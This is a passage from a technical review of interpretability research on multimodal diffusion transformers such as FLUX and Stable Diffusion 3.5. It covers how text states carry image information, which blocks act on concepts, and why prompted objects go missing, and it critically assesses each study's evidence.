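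To reduce the sinks, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with gated attention, which multiplies each attention output by a learned factor between 0 and 1. The gate can shrink a head's output to near zero without the head concentrating its attention on a sink. The gated model scored 0.7862 on GenEval, against 0.7861 for the ordinary one, so a model trained without strong sinks can match prompts about as well. However, its attention to text stayed low in the early denoising steps. Making the gate also depend on the denoising time raised this attention and increased the GenEval score to 0.8064. These models were small, with about 1.2 billion parameters, and generated images of 320 × 320 pixels.

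Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026), in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, report another sign that the network uses text positions for internal computation. In FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Qwen-Image and Z-Image, they found vectors of unusually large norm among the text tokens. FLUX also had some among the image tokens, but these disappeared in later layers. The researchers suggest that text tokens are convenient places for such vectors because the training loss never applies to them directly. A large norm doesn't reveal what a vector represents, so this finding doesn't show that the text tokens hold concepts.

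### How padding absorbs a reference image

Image editing provides a cleaner test, because the concept can come from a picture instead of a word. FLUX.2 accepts a reference image and processes its tokens in the same sequence as those of the text and the image being generated. In *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) gave the 9-billion-parameter version, FLUX.2 klein, instructions such as "draw a chair in this color". The instruction doesn't name the colour, so a green chair must get its colour from the reference image.

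To check what the text states contained, they first took the states after the eighth double-stream block and inserted them at the input of a new generation with an empty prompt and no reference. Claude Opus 4.7, a multimodal language model from Anthropic, judged the results and found the reference's style in 91.8% of cases but never a person's identity. For colours, which became visible in the text states only later, they used the tenth single-stream block and a single denoising step. The colour appeared in every case.

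To find out whether the model uses this information, Ge and colleagues stopped different groups of tokens from attending to the reference in every transformer block. They also transplanted text states between two edits that had the same instruction but different references and starting noise. The table shows how often the property disappeared after blocking or moved with the transplant.

| Intervention | Colour | Style | Person's identity |
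|---|---|---|---|
| block text from the reference: lost | 86.2% | 97.3% | 45.6% |
| block only padding: lost | 70.0% | 62.9% | 16.7% |
| block only instruction tokens: lost | 5.0% | 27.6% | 7.8% |
| block the generated image from the reference: lost | 13.4% | 16.4% | 76.7% |
| transplant all text states: moved | 92.0% | 87.6% | 0.7% |
| transplant only padding: moved | 85.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| transplant only instruction tokens: moved | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0.4% |

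Both interventions show that colour and style information goes from the reference into the text states, mostly the padding, and from there into the new image. This is stronger evidence than the apple transplant or the attention shares in Qwen-Image, because together the interventions test both necessity and sufficiency. They also cover hundreds of edits per property, although a single language model judged all of them.

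Information about a person's identity passes mainly from the reference tokens directly to the image tokens. Ge and colleagues say that blocking the text barely affects identity, but they report that it is lost in 45.6% of cases. The transplant shows that text states can't transfer an identity by themselves. The loss may occur because text states help preserve identity, or because blocking them disturbs the image enough to change a face.

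Ge and colleagues also tested selected examples in which they never let the generated image attend to the reference, and cut the reference off from all other tokens from a chosen block onwards. Style still appeared if the cut came after the eighth double-stream block, and colour if it came after the tenth single-stream block, but earlier cuts lost the property. By those points, the text states therefore held the property and could pass it on without further access to the reference.

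These results don't show that the word "white" in an ordinary prompt moves to the padding, because a reference image is clean from the first step, whereas the image in ordinary generation begins as noise. In both settings, though, the image-to-text path can fill text positions with visual content that affects the output. This path can also do harm when a model loses a requested concept. The visual content may end up in the padding only because a short instruction leaves far more padding tokens than words. Transplanting equal numbers of padding and instruction tokens would show whether padding is better suited to holding this content or only more plentiful.

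## Which blocks act on a concept

Researchers can look for a concept such as "white" in particular blocks as well as at particular positions in the text sequence. In FLUX.1, image patches can attend to the text in all 57 blocks. Localising a concept in depth means finding a small set of blocks where an intervention changes the concept in the image, while the same intervention in other blocks doesn't. According to the earlier work surveyed in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026), cross-attention layers in U-Nets supply the prompt's content, while self-attention layers deal more with spatial layout. MM-DiTs have no such division. Ge and colleagues point out that in FLUX.2 the interaction between text and image isn't confined to a single layer.

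An intervention on a concept can work at blocks that don't store knowledge of it. Suppose the weights of block 30 store what Batman looks like. Blanking out his name at block 10 would remove him from the picture, because block 30 would never receive the name. Retraining block 50 to erase capes might remove him too.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found such a mismatch in the language model GPT-J. For 652 facts, they used causal tracing, the method that Basu and colleagues adapted to U-Nets, to find which layers carried each fact. They then edited the weights of one layer at a time to rewrite the fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have accumulated. They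 still consider tracing informative about where a fact is carried, which is a different question from where to edit. MM-DiT blocks also add their updates to a running state, so they could show the same mismatch.

### Scoring blocks by what the text adds

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, rank blocks by how much a concept's tokens add to the image tokens. For text token $j$ and patch $i$ in block $\ell$, the contribution is

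$$\mathrm{cont}^{(\ell)}_{ij} = \Big\|\sum_{h} A^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}\, v^{(\ell,h)}_j\, W^{(\ell,h)}_o\Big\|_2$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads and $W_o$ is the projection after attention. They average this over patches, prompts and noise samples, and select the $K$ blocks with the highest scores.

The score includes the value vectors, which attention maps ignore. However, it leaves out the block's gate and doesn't adjust for the length of the image vectors, even though a contribution of a given length matters less when those vectors are already long. It also covers only the tokens that spell the concept. Li, Li and colleagues found that most attention to text in FLUX.2 goes to template tokens, so a concept could easily reach the image through tokens that the score doesn't cover.

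To test the ranking, Zarei and colleagues generate the image again but give the selected blocks a neutral prompt. "The Batman walking through a desert" becomes "a character walking through a desert" in those blocks and stays unchanged in the others. In FLUX, this takes two passes, one with each prompt, and the text states from the neutral pass overwrite those entering the selected blocks. They tested six kinds of knowledge:

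| Kind of knowledge | Concepts tested | Example | Neutral replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| artistic styles | 1,108 | Claude Monet | a painting |
| copyrighted characters | 31 | Batman | a character |
| unsafe content | 50 | a dead body covered in blood | a person |
| celebrities | 30 | Albert Einstein | a person |
| landmarks | 20 | the Eiffel Tower | a place |
| animals | 40 | a black panther | an animal |

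The experiments used FLUX, SANA (10 blocks), and PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer with 28 blocks and ordinary cross-attention. They used CLIP and the vision-language model LLaVA to check whether the concept was still present, and a separate similarity measure, CSD, to assess styles.

### How concentrated each kind of knowledge is

The most detailed results are for artistic styles in PixArt-α. Giving four of the 28 blocks a neutral prompt removed the style of about 80% of the artists. Removing Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks, and removing Van Gogh's took about 12. Given lists of artists grouped by the number of blocks required, GPT-4o associated low numbers with abstract, simple styles and high numbers with detail and texture. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o was given the groups before it described a pattern.

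In FLUX, two blocks were enough to noticeably lower the CLIP score for copyrighted characters. LLaVA's scores fell much more for characters, landmarks and celebrities than for animals, and Zarei and colleagues conclude that knowledge of animals is spread over more blocks. But the scores for animals would also fall less if the ranking had picked the wrong blocks for them.

The two-block result also has a complication specific to MM-DiTs. In PixArt-α, replacing the text input to one block does not change the text input to the others. In FLUX, the neutral text carries into every later block unless the original text states are restored after each selected block, so an intervention on two blocks may in effect cover dozens.

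Zarei and colleagues also compared their ranking in PixArt-α with an exhaustive search over all 28 runs of six consecutive blocks, including runs that wrap around from the last block to the first. The best run lowered the CLIP score for style by 0.0232, and the ranking's top six blocks lowered it by 0.0194. On CSD, the drops were 0.0812 and 0.0700. The ranking therefore achieves about 85% of the best run's effect with a small fraction of the computation. The average drop over all 28 runs would be useful for judging how much of this effect a typical set of six blocks achieves.

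### Removing blocks, blanking the text and doubling it

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling MMDiT Blocks*, instead change one block at a time. (The revised version of their paper has the title *TexTailor*.) They compare three interventions on block $\ell$, which receives text states $p^{(\ell)}$ and image vectors $x^{(\ell)}$:

- removal, which passes both on unchanged, so $p^{(\ell+1)}=p^{(\ell)}$ and $x^{(\ell+1)}=x^{(\ell)}$
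- disabling the text, which sets $p^{(\ell)}$ to zero
- enhancing the text, which replaces $p^{(\ell)}$ with $2p^{(\ell)}$

The revised study tests FLUX.1-dev, Qwen-Image and the 38-block Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on 633 prompts about colour, shape and spatial relations, with five noise seeds. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B checks whether the requested attribute is in the picture. The vision network DINOv2 and CLIP measure how similar the changed image is to the original.

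Removing one of the first or last few blocks did the most damage, while removing a middle block usually did little. Disabling the text in a block was more harmful than removing the block, especially in blocks 0–20, and less harmful late in the network. Doubling the text states in some earlier blocks improved colour and spatial relations. Li, Yang and colleagues conclude that the early blocks establish the meaning of the image and the later ones render details.

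Part of this pattern could come from the interventions themselves. If the zeros carry forward, blanking the text at block 5 of FLUX deprives 52 blocks of the prompt, apart from any prompt information the image tokens restore, while blanking it at block 50 affects only seven. Damage would then decrease with depth even if every block used the text equally. This would also help explain why disabling the text does more harm than removal, which skips a single update and leaves the prompt available to every later block.

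Zeros are also an unfamiliar input. After layer normalisation and the block's shift $\beta$, every text token enters attention as the same vector.

Doubling has a less obvious effect. Layer normalisation removes overall scale, so $\mathrm{LN}(2p)=\mathrm{LN}(p)$ apart from a tiny numerical constant. If the doubling applies to the state that enters the block, the queries, keys and values in that block are the same as before, and its text is no stronger for the image tokens. What changes is the state that leaves the block:

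$$p^{(\ell+1)} = 2p^{(\ell)} + \text{the usual update}$$

Doubling the text state halves the relative size of the update. An update of length 5 at right angles to a state of length 10 normally turns the state by 27°, but only by 14° after the state is doubled. Later updates also have less effect on the larger state. Doubling therefore appears to work by reducing how much later blocks change the text state, which would help if deeper blocks tend to lose information about the prompt. So an improvement from doubling at block 7 may come from reduced changes in any of the blocks after it.

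### Are there blocks for colour?

For practical use, Li, Yang and colleagues multiply the text states by 1.5 in five blocks of FLUX (2, 7, 12, 17 and 22) and leave the weights alone. They also tested other choices on T2I-CompBench:

| FLUX.1-dev | Colour | Shape | Texture | 2D spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 0.732 | 0.491 | 0.649 | 0.294 |
| selected blocks × 1.5 | 0.780 | 0.548 | 0.698 | 0.328 |
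| five random blocks × 1.5 | 0.762 | 0.507 | 0.649 | 0.312 |
| all blocks × 1.5 | 0.236 | 0.274 | 0.258 | 0.050 |
| selected blocks × 0.9 | 0.689 | 0.440 | 0.562 | 0.261 |

The random blocks are the most informative control. They achieve about 63% of the gain on colour and none of the gain on texture, so the selection matters, but much less for colour than the comparison with the unchanged model suggests. The result for all blocks is weak evidence about selection because the factors multiply across the 57 blocks to $1.5^{57}$, or about ten billion. At that scale, almost no update could change the text states.

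The first version of the paper used different blocks for different attributes. For FLUX, it used blocks 2–28 for colour and blocks 32–54 for the number of objects, and it presented this difference as a new finding. The revised version replaces counting with shape in the block analysis, finds that colour, shape and spatial relations behave alike, and uses one list of blocks for all attributes. Using that list also improved accuracy on two attributes that were not used to choose it, lighting (from 48.7% to 53.3%) and art style (from 65.7% to 72.3%). These results are better evidence that text states matter in general across a range of blocks than that certain blocks handle colour.

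Counting remains an exception. Scaling the whole prompt in FLUX barely changed the T2I-CompBench counting score (from 0.588 to 0.586), while scaling only the phrase with the number raised it to 0.609. The choice of tokens to scale can therefore matter as much as the choice of blocks.

### The drops at blocks 18 and 35

Li, Yang and colleagues report sharp drops at block 18 of FLUX and block 35 of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Their general explanation for sensitive late blocks is that these blocks refine the details of the output. This could apply to block 35, which is third from last, but it doesn't fit block 18, which is only a third of the way through FLUX.

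An independent experiment also singled out block 18. Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Flow*, bypassed each block of FLUX.1-dev in turn for 64 prompts and measured

$$\mathrm{vitality}(\ell) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\sum_{s,p} d\big(M_{\text{full}}(s,p),\,M_{-\ell}(s,p)\big)$$

where $d$ is the similarity between the images from the full model and from the model without block $\ell$, for seed $s$ and prompt $p$, and $k$ is the number of prompts. The ten most vital blocks were 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56. Block 18 came fourth, behind only the first three blocks, under all four similarity measures that Avrahami and colleagues tried. Without block 0 the output was noise, without block 18 the structure of the scene and the identity of the subject changed, and without block 56 the texture and fine details changed.

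The reason may be architectural. Counting from zero, block 18 is the last of FLUX's 19 double-stream blocks. It may convert the separate text and image streams into a form that the shared weights of the single-stream blocks can use, in which case removing it would damage the image whatever the prompt asked for. This wouldn't explain block 35 of Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has no single-stream blocks.

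Block 18 may also be important for the prompt itself. It came first in Shin and colleagues' ranking of FLUX blocks by blurred attention maps, with block 17 second. In Stable Diffusion 3, the most vital blocks were 0, 7, 8 and 9, and Shin and colleagues found that blocks 7, 8 and 9 were among the five best for attention maps. If the papers number the blocks the same way, this overlap suggests that words line up with regions of the image in some of the blocks that generation depends on most. It doesn't show that removing those blocks does harm because it disrupts the match between words and regions.

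A small effect is also ambiguous, because residual connections carry the state from before the removed block to the rest of the network, and other blocks may make up for the lost update. If blocks 30 and 31 both write "white" into the patches, removing one block at a time would miss both, just as removing one token at a time misses a concept copied into two tokens.

### Comparing the studies on FLUX

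Zarei and colleagues replace only the text, in many blocks at once, with states from a real prompt. Their intervention is therefore better suited to testing whether a group of blocks is necessary for the prompt to produce a particular concept. The single-block removals in the other two studies are better for finding blocks that the whole image depends on. The studies also cover different kinds of concept. The contribution score ranked blocks for Batman and the Eiffel Tower, while Li, Yang and colleagues tested colours, shapes and positions. A direct comparison would require computing the score for colour words and checking whether the highest-scoring blocks are also those where blanking the text does the most harm.

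These studies therefore agree only that text matters more in some FLUX blocks than in others, and that early blocks have a large effect when an intervention changes the text. The idea that early blocks handle meaning and late blocks handle detail is too simple for FLUX. Li, Yang and colleagues describe blocks 20–40 as less critical, but the vital blocks 25 and 28 fall in that range. *FreeFlux* altered the position information in individual layers and found that a layer's reliance on position or content does not simply follow its depth.

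A more demanding test supplies the concept only to the selected layers. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) applies this test to lettering in SDXL, DeepFloyd IF and Stable Diffusion 3. A few attention layers receive a prompt with different words to write, while the remaining layers keep the original prompt. The new words appear and the rest of the image stays close to the original, so a small set of layers can be enough to control lettering.

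### Fine-tuning only the selected blocks

If a ranking identifies the right blocks, training those alone should be enough to add or remove a concept. Zarei and colleagues tried both in PixArt-α. To add a new subject, such as a particular dog, they used DreamBooth, which trains a model on a few photographs and ties the subject to a unique token. They trained only the nine blocks with the highest scores for "dog". The resulting model followed prompts better than a fully fine-tuned one and preserved more of the original model's ability to draw other dog breeds and its general image quality.

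Across 30 artists, training five blocks to treat a request for the artist's style as a request for "a painting" erased the style about as well as training the whole model, with less damage to other concepts. It was also 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory.

These savings are useful, but the comparison is only with training all 28 blocks. Training any five blocks leaves 23 untouched, so it should do less damage to other concepts however the five are chosen. The better results on the new subject are harder to explain this way, although full fine-tuning on a few photographs can easily overfit.

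Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show why random blocks are an essential control. In a language model with 1,024 attention heads, they used probes to select 16 that seemed to encode truthfulness. Adding a simple vector to those heads made the answers more truthful, while doing so to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. They then trained the best possible edit for each set. Editing the selected heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but editing random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 heads chosen at random and edited one at a time, five also matched full fine-tuning, and none of those five had a high probe score.

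Fine-tuning a diffusion model is also a trained edit, and training can change the output from many places in the model. It is therefore weaker evidence of where a concept is localised than a simple intervention such as swapping in a neutral prompt. The PixArt-α results show that a few blocks are enough to learn or erase a concept. Testing whether the contribution score is needed to choose those blocks would require repeating the same training on five or nine random blocks.

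## Why requested concepts go missing

Given the prompt "an apple and an orange", an MM-DiT sometimes draws only the apple. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) found that FLUX.1-dev left something out in 19% of images when the prompt named two objects and in 82% when it named six. They also counted ignored attributes, such as a requested colour, as omissions. With different starting noise, the same prompt often produces both fruits, so the text encoding must contain enough about the orange for the model to draw it. Three papers from 2026 offer different explanations based on what happens to the text states after encoding, and each has a remedy that raises benchmark scores.

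### Prompt information that fades with depth

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Reinjection*, trace the problem to the training loss, which compares predicted and true velocity for the image tokens only. Text states receive a training signal only through their effect on the image, so training does little to make deep blocks keep a concept such as "orange" readable once earlier blocks have used it. They call the result prompt forgetting.

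Their first measurement concerns neighbours. For each text token $i$ they find the $k$ most similar tokens among the text encodings, $\mathcal N_0(i)$, and again among the text states at block $\ell$, $\mathcal N_\ell(i)$, and average the overlap over all $N$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{CKNNA}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{|\mathcal N_0(i)\cap\mathcal N_\ell(i)|}{k}$$

The overlap falls steadily with depth in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev. This shows that the networks rearrange the vectors, as any transformer does to some extent.

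The second measurement is more direct. For each block, Yao and colleagues trained a small neural network to sort text states into five word classes (noun, adjective, spatial relation, numeral, other), using 499 GenEval prompts for training and 54 for testing. Accuracy fell with depth in all three models, most steeply for spatial relations. The most detailed figures, apparently for the 38-block Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, cover several noise levels, with 1,000 as pure noise:

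| Block | Noise level 900 | 500 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| 18 | 99.4% | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| 24 | 98.1% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| 30 | 94.9% | 94.8% | 89.3% |
| 36 | 93.0% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

"Forgetting" is a strong word for this. There is little change in the first half of the network, and at high noise, when the model determines what the picture contains, a probe at block 36 is still 93% accurate. The probe also predicts a word's part of speech, not the word itself. "Apple" and "orange" are both nouns, so the probe could succeed on a state that no longer distinguishes them, or fail on one that still does.

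Yao and colleagues accept that falling accuracy doesn't prove that information is gone, since it may only have become harder to decode. They tried larger probes and reported marginal gains. One probe, a two-block transformer that reads the whole text sequence, raised the 88.1% in the bottom corner of the table to 92.4%, which removes about a third of the errors. Deeper versions did worse, so the gain may be partly luck, but some of the information may have moved to other tokens.

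The remedy, prompt reinjection, adds the text states from an early block $o$ to those of every later block:

$$\tilde p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{LN}\big(p^{(\ell)}\big) + w\,\mathrm{LN}\big(p^{(o)}\big)R_\ell, \qquad w = 0.025$$

The method then restores the original mean and scale of the later block's states. The rotation $R_\ell$ is needed because different blocks use different coordinates. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the normalised states of many captions at the early and the later block, $R_\ell$ minimises $\|XR-Y\|^2$ among all rotations and reflections, and the singular value decomposition $X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$ gives $R_\ell = UV^\top$. The two normalised vectors have the same length, so one addition turns a text state by at most about 1.4°, and the effect comes from repeating the addition block after block.

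| GenEval, without → with reinjection | Overall | Two objects | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.679 → 0.706 | 0.846 → 0.886 | 0.215 → 0.250 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.718 → 0.764 | 0.917 → 0.952 | 0.258 → 0.320 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.661 → 0.699 | 0.831 → 0.849 | 0.195 → 0.253 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.876 → 0.893 | 0.944 → 0.960 | 0.755 → 0.803 |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 0.771 → 0.831 | 0.912 → 0.939 | 0.615 → 0.708 |

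The result in the last row is the most convincing because HunyuanImage-2.1 gained the most even though its settings weren't tuned. Yao and colleagues used GenEval to choose settings for the other models, but gave HunyuanImage-2.1 the settings from Stable Diffusion 3.

Some of their other results fit the diagnosis less well. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, reinjection into blocks 2–11 alone raised the overall score to 0.699, and into blocks 12–23 alone to 0.692. If the harm came from forgetting in deep blocks, reinjection into the later blocks should have helped more, although early additions also carry forward. Qwen-Image worked best with block 30 of 60 as the source, where some of the prompt information should already have been lost, though the search on that model was less thorough. Yao and colleagues also point out that the probes stay accurate at every depth with reinjection, but this would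 happen even if the image tokens were unaffected, because reinjection puts back the vectors on which the probes are most accurate.

Some failures occur even when the text states are correct. In FLUX, Mazur and colleagues found that the text states correctly represented the empty room the prompt asked for, but the image tokens never represented the room as empty, so forgetting can't explain that failure.

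### A probe for the missing orange

Baek and colleagues ask whether the text state of "orange" contains information about the unfinished picture, specifically whether it has an orange in it yet. Their tool is a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector and turns it into a probability:

$$P(\text{present}\mid k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\cdot k+b)}}$$

Here $k$ is the key vector of the object's token in one attention head. Training sets the weights $a$ and the offset $b$ while the image model stays frozen. The classifier can succeed only if a flat boundary separates the two cases.

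The training prompts had the form "a photo of a car and a book". The labels came from the finished images, and Baek and colleagues kept only cases where an object detector and a question-answering model agreed. That left 822 samples covering 71 kinds of object. Each kind had equal numbers of present and absent cases, so a probe couldn't score well by learning which objects often go missing.

Probes trained on each of the 1,368 attention heads in FLUX.1-dev had close to chance accuracy in the first blocks and the highest accuracy in the middle ones, where the best head reached 91.0%. The best 300 heads all exceeded 80%. This rise from near chance is what one would expect if the information comes from the image, because text states start every denoising step from the same encoding. The 91.0% probably overstates the best head's accuracy slightly, since it is the highest of 1,368 results on a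 validation set of 168 samples.

Accuracy also depended on the denoising step and peaked at intermediate steps. Probes trained on those steps averaged 83.8% over the best 300 heads, and 77.2% when applied to early steps. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium showed a weaker version of the same pattern for T5 tokens, with 100 of 576 heads above 77%. Probes on its CLIP tokens did poorly at every step.

The probe's output follows the picture closely. In one run with the car and the book, the book became recognisable in the predicted image at the fourth step and the car at the fifth, and their probabilities started to rise at those steps. Early on, the probes lean towards "absent" in both successful and failed runs. So what Baek and colleagues call the omission signal initially means only that the object hasn't appeared yet.

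Their remedy, Omission Signal Intervention (OSI), strengthens this signal. It takes the difference between the average key in absent and present cases and pushes the keys of the named objects along it:

$$\delta = \mathbb E[k\mid\text{absent}] - \mathbb E[k\mid\text{present}], \qquad k \leftarrow k + \alpha\, s\,\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the keys along $\delta$. The strength $\alpha$ is 5 for FLUX and 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the push applies to the best heads during the first 15 of 30 steps. It may seem backwards to push towards "absent". Baek and colleagues reason that the network responds to a stronger sign of absence by drawing the object.

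| Objects in the prompt | FLUX | FLUX, OSI | FLUX, opposite direction | FLUX, random direction | SD3.5 Medium | SD3.5 Medium, OSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

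The direction matters, since reversing it makes objects disappear. But with six objects, a random direction gives more than half of the gain, so part of the benefit comes from disturbing these keys in any direction. Applying OSI to attribute tokens also improved shape (from 0.500 to 0.582 in FLUX), but barely improved colour (from 0.792 to 0.801). OSI sometimes produced extra copies of an object.

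A further test shows that the effect depends on which token is pushed. Baek and colleagues regenerated 100 failed FLUX images while pushing the missing object's token, and the object appeared in 70% of them. When they instead pushed the tokens of objects already in the picture, the missing object appeared in 14%.

The timing fits their explanation less well. Applying OSI in only the first five steps raises two-object accuracy from 0.82 to 0.88, while leaving out the early steps yields only 0.83. Most of OSI's benefit therefore comes from steps before there is an omission to detect. OSI also doesn't use the probe during generation, and it pushes every named object equally.

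A simpler explanation is that OSI may just increase attention to the word, much as TACA does, but for chosen words and heads. Within a head, a key affects only attention weights. Pushing the key for "orange" changes its logit with an image query $q$ by $\alpha s\,(q\cdot\delta)/(\|\delta\|\sqrt d)$. If this change is positive for most patches, the word gets more attention. Measuring the attention to "orange" with and without OSI would test this explanation.

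### Messages from the image to the text

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Images Talk Back*, start from the path that makes the omission probe possible. In each block, the attention output of the text tokens has a part that comes from the text and a part that comes from the image:

$$o_p = A_{pp}\,v_p + M, \qquad M = A_{px}\,v_x$$

$A_{pp}$ and $A_{px}$ are the parts of the attention matrix that pair text queries with text keys and image keys, respectively. $M$ is called the image-to-text message. If the forming picture contains only an apple, $M$ adds information about that picture to the text states, and later blocks use those states to update the picture. The text states reset at the next step, but the latent still contains only the apple, so the loop repeats. This feedback could correct the omission or preserve it. *NitroFusion2* (2026), a method for training faster generators, also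 uses the text states' dependence on the image, by evaluating images partly from the text tokens' attention outputs.

To find out, Yang and colleagues collected 400 pairs of runs from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX. The runs in a pair had the same prompt and different starting noise, and one succeeded where the other failed. They then repeated the failed run with messages from the successful one, matched by step and block:

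$$\tilde M = (1-\lambda)\,M^{\text{failed}} + \lambda\, M^{\text{successful}}$$

They call it a rescue when this turns a failure into a success, and a disruption when the reverse transplant spoils a success.

| Transplant | Steps (of 40) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| image-to-text, success into failure, $\lambda=1$ | 1–40 | 270 of 400 rescued (67.5%) |
| image-to-text, success into failure, $\lambda=0.5$ | 1–40 | 207 of 400 rescued (51.8%) |
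| random message of matched size, $\lambda=0.5$ | 1–40 | 5 of 400 rescued (1.3%) |
| image-to-text, failure into another failure | 1–40 | 38 of 200 rescued (19.0%) |
| text-to-image, success into failure, $\lambda=1$ | 1–40 | 74 of 400 rescued (18.5%) |
| text-to-image, success into failure, $\lambda=1$ | 1–8 | 151 of 400 rescued (37.8%) |
| image-to-text, failure into success, $\lambda=1$ | 1–40 | 242 of 400 disrupted (60.5%) |
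| image-to-text, failure into success, $\lambda=0.5$ | 1–40 | 232 of 400 disrupted (58.0%) |

The messages clearly carry something that determines whether the orange appears. But random noise is a weak control because it contains nothing the network can use. The transplant between two failed runs is a fairer comparison, and there, swapping one natural message for another is enough to make the orange appear in about one run in five.

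Image-to-text transplants have a rescue rate of 67.5% over the full schedule. Transplants in steps 1–8 alone achieve about two-thirds of that, or about 45%, and late transplants rarely change the outcome. Text-to-image transplants have a rescue rate of 18.5% over the full schedule and 37.8% in steps 1–8, so the two paths differ much less in the early steps than over the full schedule.

A rescue also doesn't show that the failed run's own messages were keeping the orange out. The successful run's messages contain information about a picture with an orange, and may simply have supplied it. Testing whether the failed run's messages were keeping the orange out requires weakening them.

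### Weakening the feedback

Semantic Feedback Guidance (SFG), the remedy from Yang and colleagues, does this indirectly. At each guided step the network makes a second prediction, $v_{\text{pert}}$, with the image-to-text message strengthened by a factor $1+a$ and the text-to-image contribution weakened by $1-a$. The sampler then moves away from that prediction:

$$\hat v = v + \omega\,(v - v_{\text{pert}})$$

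Classifier-free guidance can be added on top. In the image benchmarks, SFG runs only in the first 20% of the steps.

One experiment isolated the feedback by leaving the text-to-image contribution unchanged. It tested four values of $a$ (0.20 to 0.40) with three values of $\omega$ (1, 3 and 5) on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without classifier-free guidance. All twelve settings raised the GenEval score above the base of 0.348. With the sign reversed, so that guidance amplified the feedback, all twelve lowered it, in the worst case to about half. The twelve settings share a model, prompts and noise, so they are closer to one experiment at twelve strengths than to twelve independent confirmations. Guidance away from almost any damaged prediction tends to improve images, but that doesn't explain these results by itself, because moving away from a prediction with weakened feedback should then have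 helped too.

On a version of FLUX modified to work with classifier-free guidance, adding SFG to that guidance raised the GenEval score from 0.6661 to 0.7479, compared with 0.6975 for prompt reinjection in the same test. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium the gain was smaller, from 0.6890 to 0.7110. A variant called iSFG needs less computation because it changes the messages directly, without a second prediction. It scored 0.6868 on FLUX and 0.7047 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

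Counting, position and matching colours to objects account for almost three-quarters of the gain on FLUX, so these totals are a limited measure of whether missing objects were recovered. GenEval's detector also makes mistakes. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) reports 83% agreement with human annotators, who agreed with each other 88% of the time. Of the 227 images marked as failures for *EPIC* (2026), a method for controlling composition during generation, GPT-5.5 judged that 190 met the prompt. The share of false failures should be lower in models with more real ones, but some "rescues" may only have made images easier for the detector to classify correctly.

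### Can the signal and the feedback account both be right?

The omission probe depends on the image-to-text path. Without information from the image, the text state of "orange" would be the same whether or not the picture contained an orange. Baek and colleagues strengthen a signal that arrives by this path, while Yang and colleagues weaken the path, yet both methods make oranges appear more often in the generated images. The two methods should have opposite effects if information from the image only pushed "orange" towards "absent" and both methods worked as described.

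Yang and colleagues studied this by applying the probes that Baek and colleagues had released for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to 500 new pairs of runs. The prompts contained one or two objects, and the runs used no classifier-free guidance. They counted a warning when the omission reading for an object stayed unusually high, compared with successful runs, for three steps in a row. Of the 539 objects tracked in the failed runs, 390 triggered a warning. From the start of the warning, the reading was high in 75.4% of the remaining steps. The text states therefore often contained the information that something was missing, but the model usually failed to correct the omission.

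With feedback suppression at every step, that share fell to 27.6%, and 349 of 485 failed runs (72.0%) succeeded. Suppression also made 81 of 486 successful runs (16.7%) fail. For two-object prompts, it fixed 61.5% of failed runs and spoiled 26.4% of successful ones. At those rates, suppression at this strength would cause more failures than it fixes in a model that already gets more than about 70% of two-object prompts right. However, the pairs come from prompts with mixed outcomes, so the rates may not carry over.

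The two accounts are compatible if the message carries other information besides an object's absence. The message brings the apple, the background and the layout into every text token, and weakening it reduces all of that, whereas OSI strengthens one direction in the keys of the named objects. The information about absence could be useful while the rest of the message is harmful. If this conjecture is right, suppressing everything in the message except the part that contributes to the omission direction should rescue more runs than suppressing the whole message.

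The probe study only partly supports this. Yang and colleagues took the readings from the ordinary prediction $v$, in which the messages have their full strength, so the readings fell because the pictures improved. The study therefore can't show what happens to the omission signal when the path itself is weaker. The probes were also poor detectors in this setting. Their threshold was one that 10% of successful calibration runs exceeded. In a test of only 64 runs on new noise, they caught 41% of failures with one object and 50% with two, with false alarms in 18% and 20% of successes.

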